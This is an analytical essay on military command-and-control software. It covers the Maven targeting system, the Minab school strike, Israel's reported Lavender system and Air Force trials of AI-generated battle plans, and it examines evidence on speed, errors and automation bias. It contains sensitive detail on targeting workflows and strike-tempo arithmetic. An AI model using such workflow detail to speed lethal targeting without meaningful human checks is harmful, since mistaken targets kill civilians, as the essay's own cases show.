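Much of what went wrong in 2007 had been foreseeable for decades. *Guidelines for Automating Command and Control Functions in Field Units*, a 1984 manual by Stewart, Ross and Tiede for US Army officers, advised them to let operators try the equipment as early as possible, to remember the limits of the radio network, and to "avoid even the appearance of adding to the workload". As a warning, it reprinted a newspaper column in which the humorist Art Buchwald offers to record his wife's hair appointment on a floppy disk so that she can look it up, although she already knows when it is.

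User-centred design turns this advice into a procedure. Cowen, Lemon and Gill-Hesselgrave (2014), in *User-Centered Design (UCD) Process Description*, explain how a US Navy laboratory does it. Users first describe their work with cards and sticky notes, and designers use these to build a model of the tasks and decisions. The designers then sketch screens on paper and walk users through them before building rough prototypes and then realistic ones. At each stage they go back to the users and correct the design. A menu that lists everything the software can do is a sign that designers started from the machine instead of the users' work. A design based on the work keeps the most urgent information in view, with summaries one layer down and detailed tools below those. Cowen and colleagues expect this method to save money and training time, but their report does not test it.

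In *Raptor* (2009), Hall, a US Army major at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, tested a redesigned display, a prototype called RAPTOR, against an experimental version of an interface the Army already had. RAPTOR's designers used ecological interface design, which means drawing the relationships that govern the work so that people can see them without calculating. Users of the comparison interface got much of their information from a map and standard written reports, including reports on each company's supplies. RAPTOR used graphics to show each side's strength, the ratio between them, and whether units were keeping to the plan in space and time.

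Graphing the ratio of forces could help a commander see how a battle is going. In an invented example, 30 vehicles attack 20, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Later the attacker has 24 left and the defender 9, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. The attacking commander would have to find four numbers in written reports and do two divisions to notice that the battle is going well, but could see it on a graph as a rising line.

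Each of Hall's participants used only one of the two interfaces, in two simulated operations, an attack and a raid. They had to collect information about both sides, put it together and report it. Hall measured:

- how quickly and how accurately they reported the situation
- how quickly and how accurately they reported the facts the commander had listed as critical
- how long they took to recognise critical events
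- how high they rated their workload during the task
- how often they had to ask for more information.

People performed significantly better with RAPTOR than with the other interface in six of seven statistical comparisons. Those using the other interface also made their own aids for the task, which Hall reproduces in an appendix of more than 15 pages. Such improvised notes are useful to a designer because they show what the screen should have provided.

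The two groups faced the same battles, so the experiment is good evidence that layout alone can change how well people follow a fight. It is weaker evidence of how large the benefit would be in a real headquarters, because the laboratory had no overloaded radio network and Hall's supervisor, Lawrence Shattuck, had co-written earlier work on RAPTOR. Better graphics would have helped the British planners who struggled with menus and zooming. They would not have helped the chief of staff who was looking for the Javelin group, because a graph drawn from positions that are 20 minutes old is wrong even if it is easy to read.

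### Delta and Next Generation Command and Control

Ukraine's Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites and people on the ground onto one map, which users can open in a web browser on a laptop, tablet or phone. It began outside normal military software procurement. Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that flew reconnaissance drones, started it in the years after Russia's first invasion in 2014, so some of the people shaping the software were also collecting the information that went into it. The Ministry of Defence later took it over, and the government approved it for use across the armed forces in February 2023.

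This avoids the special terminals of the British system, but it makes each user's login worth stealing. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency response team warned that a compromised Defence Ministry email account was sending Delta users instructions to update their security certificates. The messages linked to files that installed data-stealing software.

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control is meant to replace many separate command programs with applications that share the same data. In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by the defence company Anduril an almost $100 million contract to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. That September the division started a series of exercises called Ivy Sting so that soldiers could try the software in stages while engineers kept changing it. This approach is close to what Cowen and colleagues recommend, with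 a whole division as the test group.

In the same month, the Army's chief technology officer rated an early version "very high risk" in an internal memo. The Army could not control which users saw which data, see what they did with it, or verify that the software was secure. Army officials later said they had dealt with the problems. In a tent, a guard at the entrance controls who can read the whiteboard. When a whole division shares the board over a network, the software has to control each user's access to each piece of data without hiding what the staff need to see.

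## Maven Smart System: choosing targets on a single screen

Delta and the British planning system both show a battle on a shared digital map. On Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for intelligence and targeting, a user can also pick a target on the map, choose an aircraft or missile to hit it, and order the strike. American forces relied on it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On the first day, a strike killed more than 100 children at a primary school in the town of Minab. An American military database apparently still listed the school as a naval facility.

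Project Maven started in 2017 to bring AI to American forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the software in detail. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so much of the information comes from people who built or bought the system.

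### One target, from detection to damage

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher on a truck, parked beside a warehouse. The launcher is invented, but the steps follow CSIS:

1. *Data.* The drone's video goes onto the same map as satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its map from 179 data sources.
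2. *Detection.* A computer-vision model picks out the truck in the video, labels it and draws a yellow box around it.
3. *Validation.* An analyst looks at the picture and confirms or rejects the label. To compare it with a radar image of the same spot, the analyst doesn't need to open another program.
4. *Options.* The user selects the launcher, and the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, considering time, distance and fuel. A drone 40 nautical miles away that flies at 160 knots needs 15 minutes. A fighter 100 nautical miles away needs only 12 and a half minutes at 480 knots, but burns more fuel.
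5. *Approval.* The user chooses one and orders the strike.
6. *Assessment.* New video of the site appears on the same screen, so the user can check whether the strike destroyed the launcher.

In the Iran war, the software also drafted courses of action for the attacking units, including the direction of attack and the munitions to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

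The ranking is at about level 3 or 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so a person still chooses, but it is calculated without rechecking the target. If the truck is carrying a crane instead of missiles, the software will still calculate correctly that the fighter can get there first. The analyst's check in step 3 and any further review before step 5 protect against that mistake.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. On another occasion he said "six, eight, ten", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Some analysts had to collect printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that people spent 97% of their time gathering data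 and 3% analysing it, which would be 18 minutes of analysis in a ten-hour shift.

Much of the data went unexamined. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. This is a strong argument for automatic detection, because even a mediocre detector is better than nobody looking. There is also a good argument for putting everything on one screen, which removes copying errors. But it also removes some chances to notice that something is wrong with a target. People could spot problems when they carried a target from one system to the next, much as the British engineer caught mistakes while copying out a plan.

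### What language models add

With a language model, the user can ask about the data in ordinary words, such as which launchers have moved since yesterday. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) until 2025, told Manson that such models can search thousands of detections for patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. Palantir offers one tool for asking questions about uploaded documents and another for building assistants that can access an organisation's own information.

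An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, an hour's work would take 72 seconds. CSIS repeats the figures without saying which tasks they cover or how they were measured.

A written answer is also harder to check than a yellow box. The analyst can look at the picture inside the box, but a sentence such as "the compound houses a naval unit" might come from this morning's video or a ten-year-old database entry. The operator needs a quick way to find the source and its date, which is what Nelson and Bolla wanted for aircraft identities in 2005.

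Anthropic's Claude was the first language model in Maven. Futurism, citing newspaper sources, reported that it helped "identify points of interest for military intelligence officers". In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove Claude from their military products, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks. Changing the model also affects operators, because a new one may make different mistakes from those they have learned to look for.

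### From five commands to 100,000 users

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to give Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). All the combatant commands now use it. In September 2026 a Pentagon official put the number of personnel using it at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

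Earlier user counts are less clear. In Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of NGA, gives 20,000 active users for NGA Maven, the image-analysis part of the programme, but CSIS gives the same figure for Maven Smart System.

NATO's own version of Maven became fully operational on 22 June 2026. In *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, Rozouvan (2026) reports that the alliance keeps the data on its own servers and can use models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta.

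The Pentagon is also adding logistics, supply and budget data to Maven. According to Defense One, the Iran war showed that commanders needed a 90-day picture of their munitions when planning operations. The added data could improve strike plans, but it also makes more people depend on the same records. If one of those records is wrong, it can mislead an intelligence analyst, a planner and a commander who all believe they are looking at separate evidence.

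### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven's performance comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran in 2023 and 2024. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Whitworth later said the corps had matched and even exceeded the older cell's performance.

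The reduction in staff may be less than a hundredfold, because the 2,000 people could include supporting staff outside the cell, while the 20 were all in it. The newer team also relied on people outside the cell to train the image models and keep the data feeds running, and it was working in an exercise, without a real enemy.

Neither CSIS nor Breaking Defense explains what "performance" covered. Whitworth's other evidence was about speed. In one exercise, for example, the time from detecting a target to attacking it fell from hours to minutes. The organisers of an exercise know what every target really is, so they could count how often the 20 people chose the wrong one. That count would be a better measure of the software than the size of the team.

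CSIS writes that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before, but it gives no source for the earlier capacity. The total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how many targets were already on a list, and it includes any strikes on the wrong building.

The public figure for Maven's errors covers only object recognition in images. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. A Ukrainian drone developer told the paper that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

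The quality of the analyst's check matters a great deal when the software makes this many mistakes. Suppose it labels 1,000 objects and gets 400 wrong. If analysts catch 84% of the wrong labels, 64 get through. If they are rushed or trust the software too much and catch only half, 200 get through. This calculation is rough, because an analyst who names 84% of objects correctly may not catch 84% of the software's mistakes. Most wrong labels would also never lead to a strike, and the models have probably improved since 2024.

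These percentages cannot be turned into an error rate for strikes. An image model could correctly recognise a two-storey building in Minab without identifying it as a school. None of these accounts gives the share of approved targets that turned out to be wrong.

### How long a person has to decide

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds:

24 × 60 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 86.4 seconds

The US Army is aiming for a faster pace. Whitworth said in 2025 that its leaders wanted units using Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, choosing some targets and dismissing others. If 20 people worked at the same time, as in the corps's exercises, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The Army's goal doesn't specify that number of people, and the time per decision would change with how many people actually decide.

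| People deciding | Average time per decision at 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 seconds |
| 5 | 18 seconds |
| 20 | 72 seconds |
| 100 | 6 minutes |

Neither the 86 seconds nor the 72 seconds is the time that anyone spent reviewing a target. The 86 seconds is the average gap between one strike and the next, and many people can be reviewing targets during that gap. A standard formula from queueing theory connects the two:

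targets under review at once = review time ÷ gap between targets

If a thousand targets a day arrive 86.4 seconds apart and each is reviewed for 30 minutes, about 21 are under review at any moment. Twenty-one teams working around the clock could therefore review them all, so the gap between targets does not measure the time spent on each one.

Staff can also prepare many targets beforehand, especially bases and other buildings that don't move. Ten analysts who spend two hours on each target can prepare 1,000 in 25 eight-hour days. On the day of the attack, staff only have to check that nothing has changed.

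The 72 seconds is closer to a real limit, because the Army's goal is about decisions, not strikes. But it is an average, and people can divide their time unevenly. If 900 easy decisions take 40 seconds each, the remaining 100 can take six minutes each. This only works if operators know which decisions are hard. They can easily see that a moving truck with a blurred outline is a hard case, but they may not notice that a walled compound is one too if the database has listed it as a naval facility for years.

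### The school in Minab

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on the morning of 28 February 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Another UN document cited information that at least 168 people had died. Just Security instead describes three strikes and identifies the weapon as the Tomahawk, which no country in the war other than the United States is known to operate.

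The American military had evidence almost at once that the site of the school had been hit, an official told the Associated Press (2026). By 23 October the Pentagon had still not published its investigation. What is known about the American mistake therefore comes mainly from satellite images and from unnamed people who spoke to reporters:

- *2013 to 2017.* The school becomes visibly separate from the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area appears by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
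- *2019.* An American intelligence analyst notices the changes and flags them. The people choosing targets never see the note because their systems are not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises.
- *Before the strike.* The Pentagon's target-development platform shows repeated warnings that old intelligence needs checking again. Officials bypass them for "expediency", three sources told CNN, whose report appears in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
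- *The first day of the war.* Maven includes the site among its recommended targets, according to people involved in the internal review who spoke to Bloomberg. They also said that some Central Command staff had placed too much confidence in its recommendations. EconoTimes relays their account.

According to Just Security, a preliminary American inquiry reportedly attributed the strike to an outdated code in the Defense Intelligence Agency's target records. No published inquiry has found that AI caused it. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, and officials who spoke to The New York Times called it "human error" regardless of how the target was selected.

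This is compatible with Bloomberg's account. The wrong record was years older than the recommendation, and a slower process using the same record could have led to the same strike. In 1999, before Maven existed, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after staff got the location of their intended target wrong and checked it against databases that lacked the embassy's new address. The software may still have made the mistake more likely. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, and staff might have used some of that time to look at a recent photograph. Bloomberg also reported that civilian-harm specialists, whose team had lost staff, did not assess the site. More specialists might have caught the error with or without AI.

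The reported warnings matter most for the design of the interface. If CNN's sources are right, the software indicated that the intelligence was old, but officials could proceed anyway. They might do so because checking takes time. If 200 of 1,000 targets carried such a warning and each check took an hour, twenty analysts would need ten hours in the first day of a war. An interface could instead hold back each flagged target by default until someone had checked it. That delay could be dangerous with a missile launcher about to fire, but much less so with a building that had stood in the same place for over a decade.

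Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies partly on Bloomberg. The military has also tightened its rules for refreshing old targets. Maven still can't correct the official intelligence databases by itself, so a person has to do it. Officials reportedly bypassed the earlier flags, and more flags will help only if people act on them. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that by November Palantir was promoting its work on civilian protection.

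### Whether approval proves control

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the testimony of Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told lawmakers. She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and that someone supervising several systems may not spot a wrong recommendation before it does harm. She said AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

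The Pentagon says that Maven does not independently select or remove targets, and that human commanders decide on strikes. The Yeshiva World reported this six days after the hearing, in its article on the changes after Minab. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision on the school.

Both sides could be right. Mysyshyn objected that a person can be formally responsible for a decision that the software has largely shaped, which can be true even if Maven does not fire weapons by itself. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also covers the use of AI before firing, in choosing whom to target and weighing expected harm to civilians. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that wording does not specify how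 much an officer must know before approving a target on a screen.

Evidence of human control would have to show what people did before they approved a target. The software could log whether they opened the images behind a recommendation and how old those images were. A low rejection rate would prove little unless an exercise included planted errors. Researchers have run experiments on how far people trust machine advice. A commander might reasonably object that logs and planted errors take time away from the real work, but in an exercise the loss is small.

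### Lavender and the twenty-second check

A dispute over Israeli targeting in Gaza shows how widely a military and its critics can disagree about what a human check involves. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported on a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Maven's image models look for objects, but according to Abraham, Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. He reported that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war.

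One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm the person was a man. According to the sources, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found the system right about 90% of the time, and then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying data. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700. Checking that each target was a man would catch very few of those errors, because most of the wrongly marked people would presumably be men too.

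The Israeli military denied this. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one, and that the "system" was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

| | Abraham's sources | The Israeli military |
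|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | An AI system that marks people as suspected militants | A database that cross-references intelligence |
| What the analyst does | Often little more than confirm that the target is a man | Examines each target independently |
| Evidence offered | Interviews with six unnamed officers | An official statement of its rules and practice |

Part of the disagreement may be over words, since a database that combines phone records, contacts and other signs into a ranking could do much the same job as a system that "identifies" militants. The disagreement about checking is more substantial. Analysts may not have followed the rule that they must examine every target, and six officers cannot know what happened in every unit. Records of what each analyst opened, and for how long, would be much better evidence than the rule or the officers' accounts.

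The 20 seconds is the time an officer reported spending, while the 72 seconds in the Army's goal is an average calculated by dividing up an hour. More time would not necessarily have helped the officer if all he had to look at was a name and a score. In Minab, too, a reviewer could have spent an hour on the file and still taken the site for a naval facility, unless somebody opened a recent picture.

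## Air Force trials of machine-generated battle plans

During a war, nobody gives a human staff and planning software the same problem, so it is hard to tell whether the staff would have planned a strike better than the software did. The US Air Force began making that comparison in April 2025, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each two-week round in Las Vegas, programmers built planning tools, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft from radar consoles, worked through simulated battles with and without them. In the third round, the Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans workable, compared with 48% of the plans that people made.

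### From a description of the battle to a list of options

A course-of-action generator takes a description of a battle and returns candidate plans. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe an early one that they built at the US Army Research Laboratory on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model. It works like this:

1. *Instructions.* The language model starts with a fixed text. This tells it to assist a commander, summarises Army doctrine on types of attack and defence, and lists the two orders that units can obey: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit.
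2. *Situation.* The staff enter the objective and the terrain, such as a river with four bridges, and a list of every known unit with its type, side and position.
3. *Options.* The model writes several plans, each with a name, a purpose and an order for every friendly unit. The software draws the orders as arrows on a map.
4. *Corrections.* The user picks a plan and asks for changes in ordinary words, for instance that both aviation units should attack the enemy's aviation.
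5. *Check.* Once the user approves the plan, a simulator runs it many times and reports the score and the losses on each side.

The simulator was a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. After two rounds of human corrections, the best version's average score was 3.4% below a human expert's, and it lost more of its own units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because its units followed their first order to the end, while the expert could redirect units with a mouse throughout the battle. The test therefore compared a plan with a person playing the game, against an enemy that mostly held fixed positions.

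The scoring is also questionable because a plan that destroys ten enemy units and loses five gets the same points for casualties as one that destroys five and loses none. Many commanders would strongly prefer the second. In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (2025), a critique of COA-GPT and similar systems, the Italian Army major Gallitelli warns against relying too much on such numbers and recalls the American "body count" in Vietnam.

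Later systems do more to check their plans. *IFPV* (2026) describes a planner that tests its candidate plans against a simulated adversary. In simulation, it improved mission success by 19.4% over a language model that wrote its plan in one step. Planning software has also reached the American commands for the Pacific and Europe through Thunderforge, a Pentagon project. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises results from the project, but the 36% is the vendor's own figure.

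COA-GPT left the user to choose among its options. The tools in the second DASH round did too, but they also ranked the options, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. When an order to deal with a target came in, the software listed the available weapons from best to worst, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose one.

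### Three rounds in 2025

The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each round of DASH tested software for one of them. In the first round, the software had to identify useful responses to a unit or event, such as attack, rescue or resupply. In the second, it had to match a weapon to a target. In the third, it had to build a fuller course of action, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft.

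The figures in the table come mainly from three official accounts. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) covers the first round, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* covers the second, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* covers the third. Deb Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force wing that hosts the trials.

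| | DASH 1 (April) | DASH 2 (July) | DASH 3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software teams | 4 companies, 1 military | 6 companies, 1 military | 6 companies, 1 military |
| Operators | American, Canadian | American | American, Canadian, British |
| Speed | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Options | Three times as many valid ones | 30 times as many | No total given |
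| Quality | Errors on a par with people's | Accuracy on a par with people's | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the trials, told The War Zone that people in the second round took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). That makes the software 120 times faster, or 400 times faster per option. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the software was 16 times faster, and one operator recalled taking about 10 minutes without help. These figures probably measure different things, since some may include the time a person spent choosing.

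Claude also said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. He blamed the short development time. A single correction would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90% for one company's tool.

The higher score in the third round does not show that programmers had solved the weather problem. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield manually. A tool could presumably score 97% in that round and still send infrared weapons into cloud.

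### Who scored the plans, and how fair the comparison was

The Air Force, which wanted the software, ran the trials and scored the plans. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains what made a plan viable, how many plans the scorers read, or whether they knew which ones a machine had written. Scorers who knew a plan came from software, and expected software to be thorough, may have read it more generously.

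The 97% belongs to the best of several tools, while the 48% is the overall figure for people. Henley doesn't give the scores of the other tools or of the best human crew. The human figure also makes crews look less capable than they may be, because a crew needs only one good plan. If it draws up three, each with a 48% chance of being viable, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.52³ ≈ 86%

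This assumes that the three plans fail independently, which is optimistic if the same misunderstanding affects all three. The crew also has to pick the right plan.

Ohlund listed reasons for caution. The crews were mostly trained in air operations, but the problems included a strange electronic signal and a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews were deliberately put under pressure, with an hour to work and unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally use. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents. The crews had to remember the contents, but the company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could read them.

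The result is still informative despite these conditions, because a war could easily present a tired crew with an unfamiliar problem and a thick briefing, and the software would help most then. But the 48% figure is weak evidence of how well experienced planners do familiar work.

Some of the improvement in the first round may also have come from practice, because the crews worked through similar scenarios first without the tools and then with them. The Navy researchers who tested the TADMUS display in the 1990s had varied the order to control for this.

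### Judging a plan that somebody else built

With such a tool, the operator mostly judges plans instead of composing them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a battle manager in the third round, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. This works well for an operator who can recognise what a plan is missing.

An error such as choosing an infrared weapon despite cloud can be harder to recognise in another planner's work. A person who chooses the weapon has to think about how it finds its target, and may remember the cloud at that point. A reviewer sees a finished plan with a sensible route, a suitable aircraft and enough fuel, and has to think of the cloud unprompted. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors of this kind take more expertise to correct than blatant ones. Some checks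 are still much quicker than planning once a reviewer thinks to make them, such as checking whether a bomber has enough fuel for its route.

The software is most helpful when it suggests something the operator would never have considered, but the operator may be least able to judge that suggestion. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that to investigate something he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft, when a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. He could presumably tell that using a satellite was a good idea, but perhaps not whether a particular satellite would pass over in time.

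In the second round, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, an operator would need 50 minutes to read the options for one problem. People will read only the top few, so the ranking largely determines which plans they consider.

Review also uses up some of the time saved. If the software takes a minute and a careful check takes ten, the whole job takes 11 minutes instead of 19, a saving of 42%. That is well short of the "up to 90%" that Ohlund gave for the machine's recommendations alone. The official accounts of 2025 don't include the share of plans that were still unworkable after a crew had checked them, which would be the most useful figure.

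### Linking the tools together in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force joined the three functions into one chain in an experiment called MASH. One company's software proposed actions, another's matched weapons to them, and a third's built the courses of action. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes the operators as "expert evaluators" who looked for faults in the software's logic and reported them to programmers sitting behind them. Captain Adam Sochia said a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time. This is a better measure than the machine's speed alone because it includes any time the crew spent on the results, but it is one officer's estimate after a week of practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that analysis of the data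 was still under way.

Errors can build up along such a chain. If each of three steps is right 97% of the time and nobody catches the mistakes, about 91% of the results are right (0.97³). Ohlund's team counts 13 steps to produce a plan that units can carry out, and at 97% each, about two-thirds of the plans would be right. The true figure could be higher if later steps catch earlier mistakes, or lower if the harder steps are less reliable.

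The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026, with a member of the Space Force leading the crew. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that new software measured each run as it happened, so operators and companies could see the effect of the tools immediately. Henley gives no speed or viability figures. Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more like those in war, but they will make viability harder to score, since experts may disagree about which plans are acceptable.

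### Too much trust and too little

Growing trust in the tools, which the DASH reports mention as good news, is good only if people trust the right plans. Operators can err by accepting a bad recommendation (automation bias) or by rejecting a good one because it came from a machine (algorithm aversion).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both overtrust and undertrust in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Respondents had to identify an aircraft, then got advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some respondents read that the adviser was highly competent and others that it was less so. This design can distinguish people who trusted the advice too much, by switching from a right answer to a wrong one, from people who trusted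 it too little, by keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice.

People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and how the adviser was described.

Henley praised the first DASH tools for needing minimal training. If the pattern Horowitz and Kahn found applies to battle managers, a short introduction might give a crew just enough knowledge to trust the software too much. But their survey compared different people rather than following anyone through a course, so it cannot show that a little training causes over-reliance.

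*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Of the 529 cadets invited from a compulsory course, 236 completed it for a small amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. The cadets were less likely than this group to misjudge the advice, and their trust was closer to what the adviser deserved.

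Kahn and colleagues think military education and teaching about AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Timing might also explain some of it, because the public answered no later than mid-2023 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. The result is encouraging, but the cadets weren't yet officers and completed the survey in a median of 12 minutes with no radio to monitor, so it is not evidence about a battle manager with six tasks waiting.

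Better software may make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a tool is right 70% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its bad plans, six bad plans get through for every hundred the tool produces. If the tool improves to 97% and the reviewers no longer check at all, only three get through. The more accurate tool is still safer, provided its remaining mistakes are no more serious than the old ones, even though the reviewers no longer catch any of them.

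Rejecting good plans can also waste time. If a crew turns down one in ten of the good plans from the 97% tool, it discards nearly ten of every hundred plans the tool produces and may have to spend another 19 minutes replacing each one. The War Zone describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. The account does not make clear whether he was wrong, which is a common difficulty with such cases.

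Kahn and colleagues present the *Vincennes* as another example, saying that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the airliner as civilian. This claim goes further than the Navy's investigation did. Aegis had recorded the right data, but the track still carried an operator's label of "unknown, assumed enemy", and the crew's error was more in misreading the computer or failing to look at it than in overruling it.

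### Showing confidence, and asking for a judgment first

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend combining training, design and procedure to reduce over-reliance. The simplest design measure is for the software to display the estimated probability that each plan is workable. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents reacted to what they read about an adviser's competence, so operators would probably react to a number too. That number must therefore be accurate, meaning that about nine in ten of the plans marked 90% should turn out to be workable.

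A tool with a high overall success rate can still fail often under particular conditions. For example, if one problem in ten involves cloud, and a tool fails on 30% of those problems but on no others, it succeeds 97% of the time overall. On a cloudy day, however, an operator should expect about three in ten of its plans to be bad.

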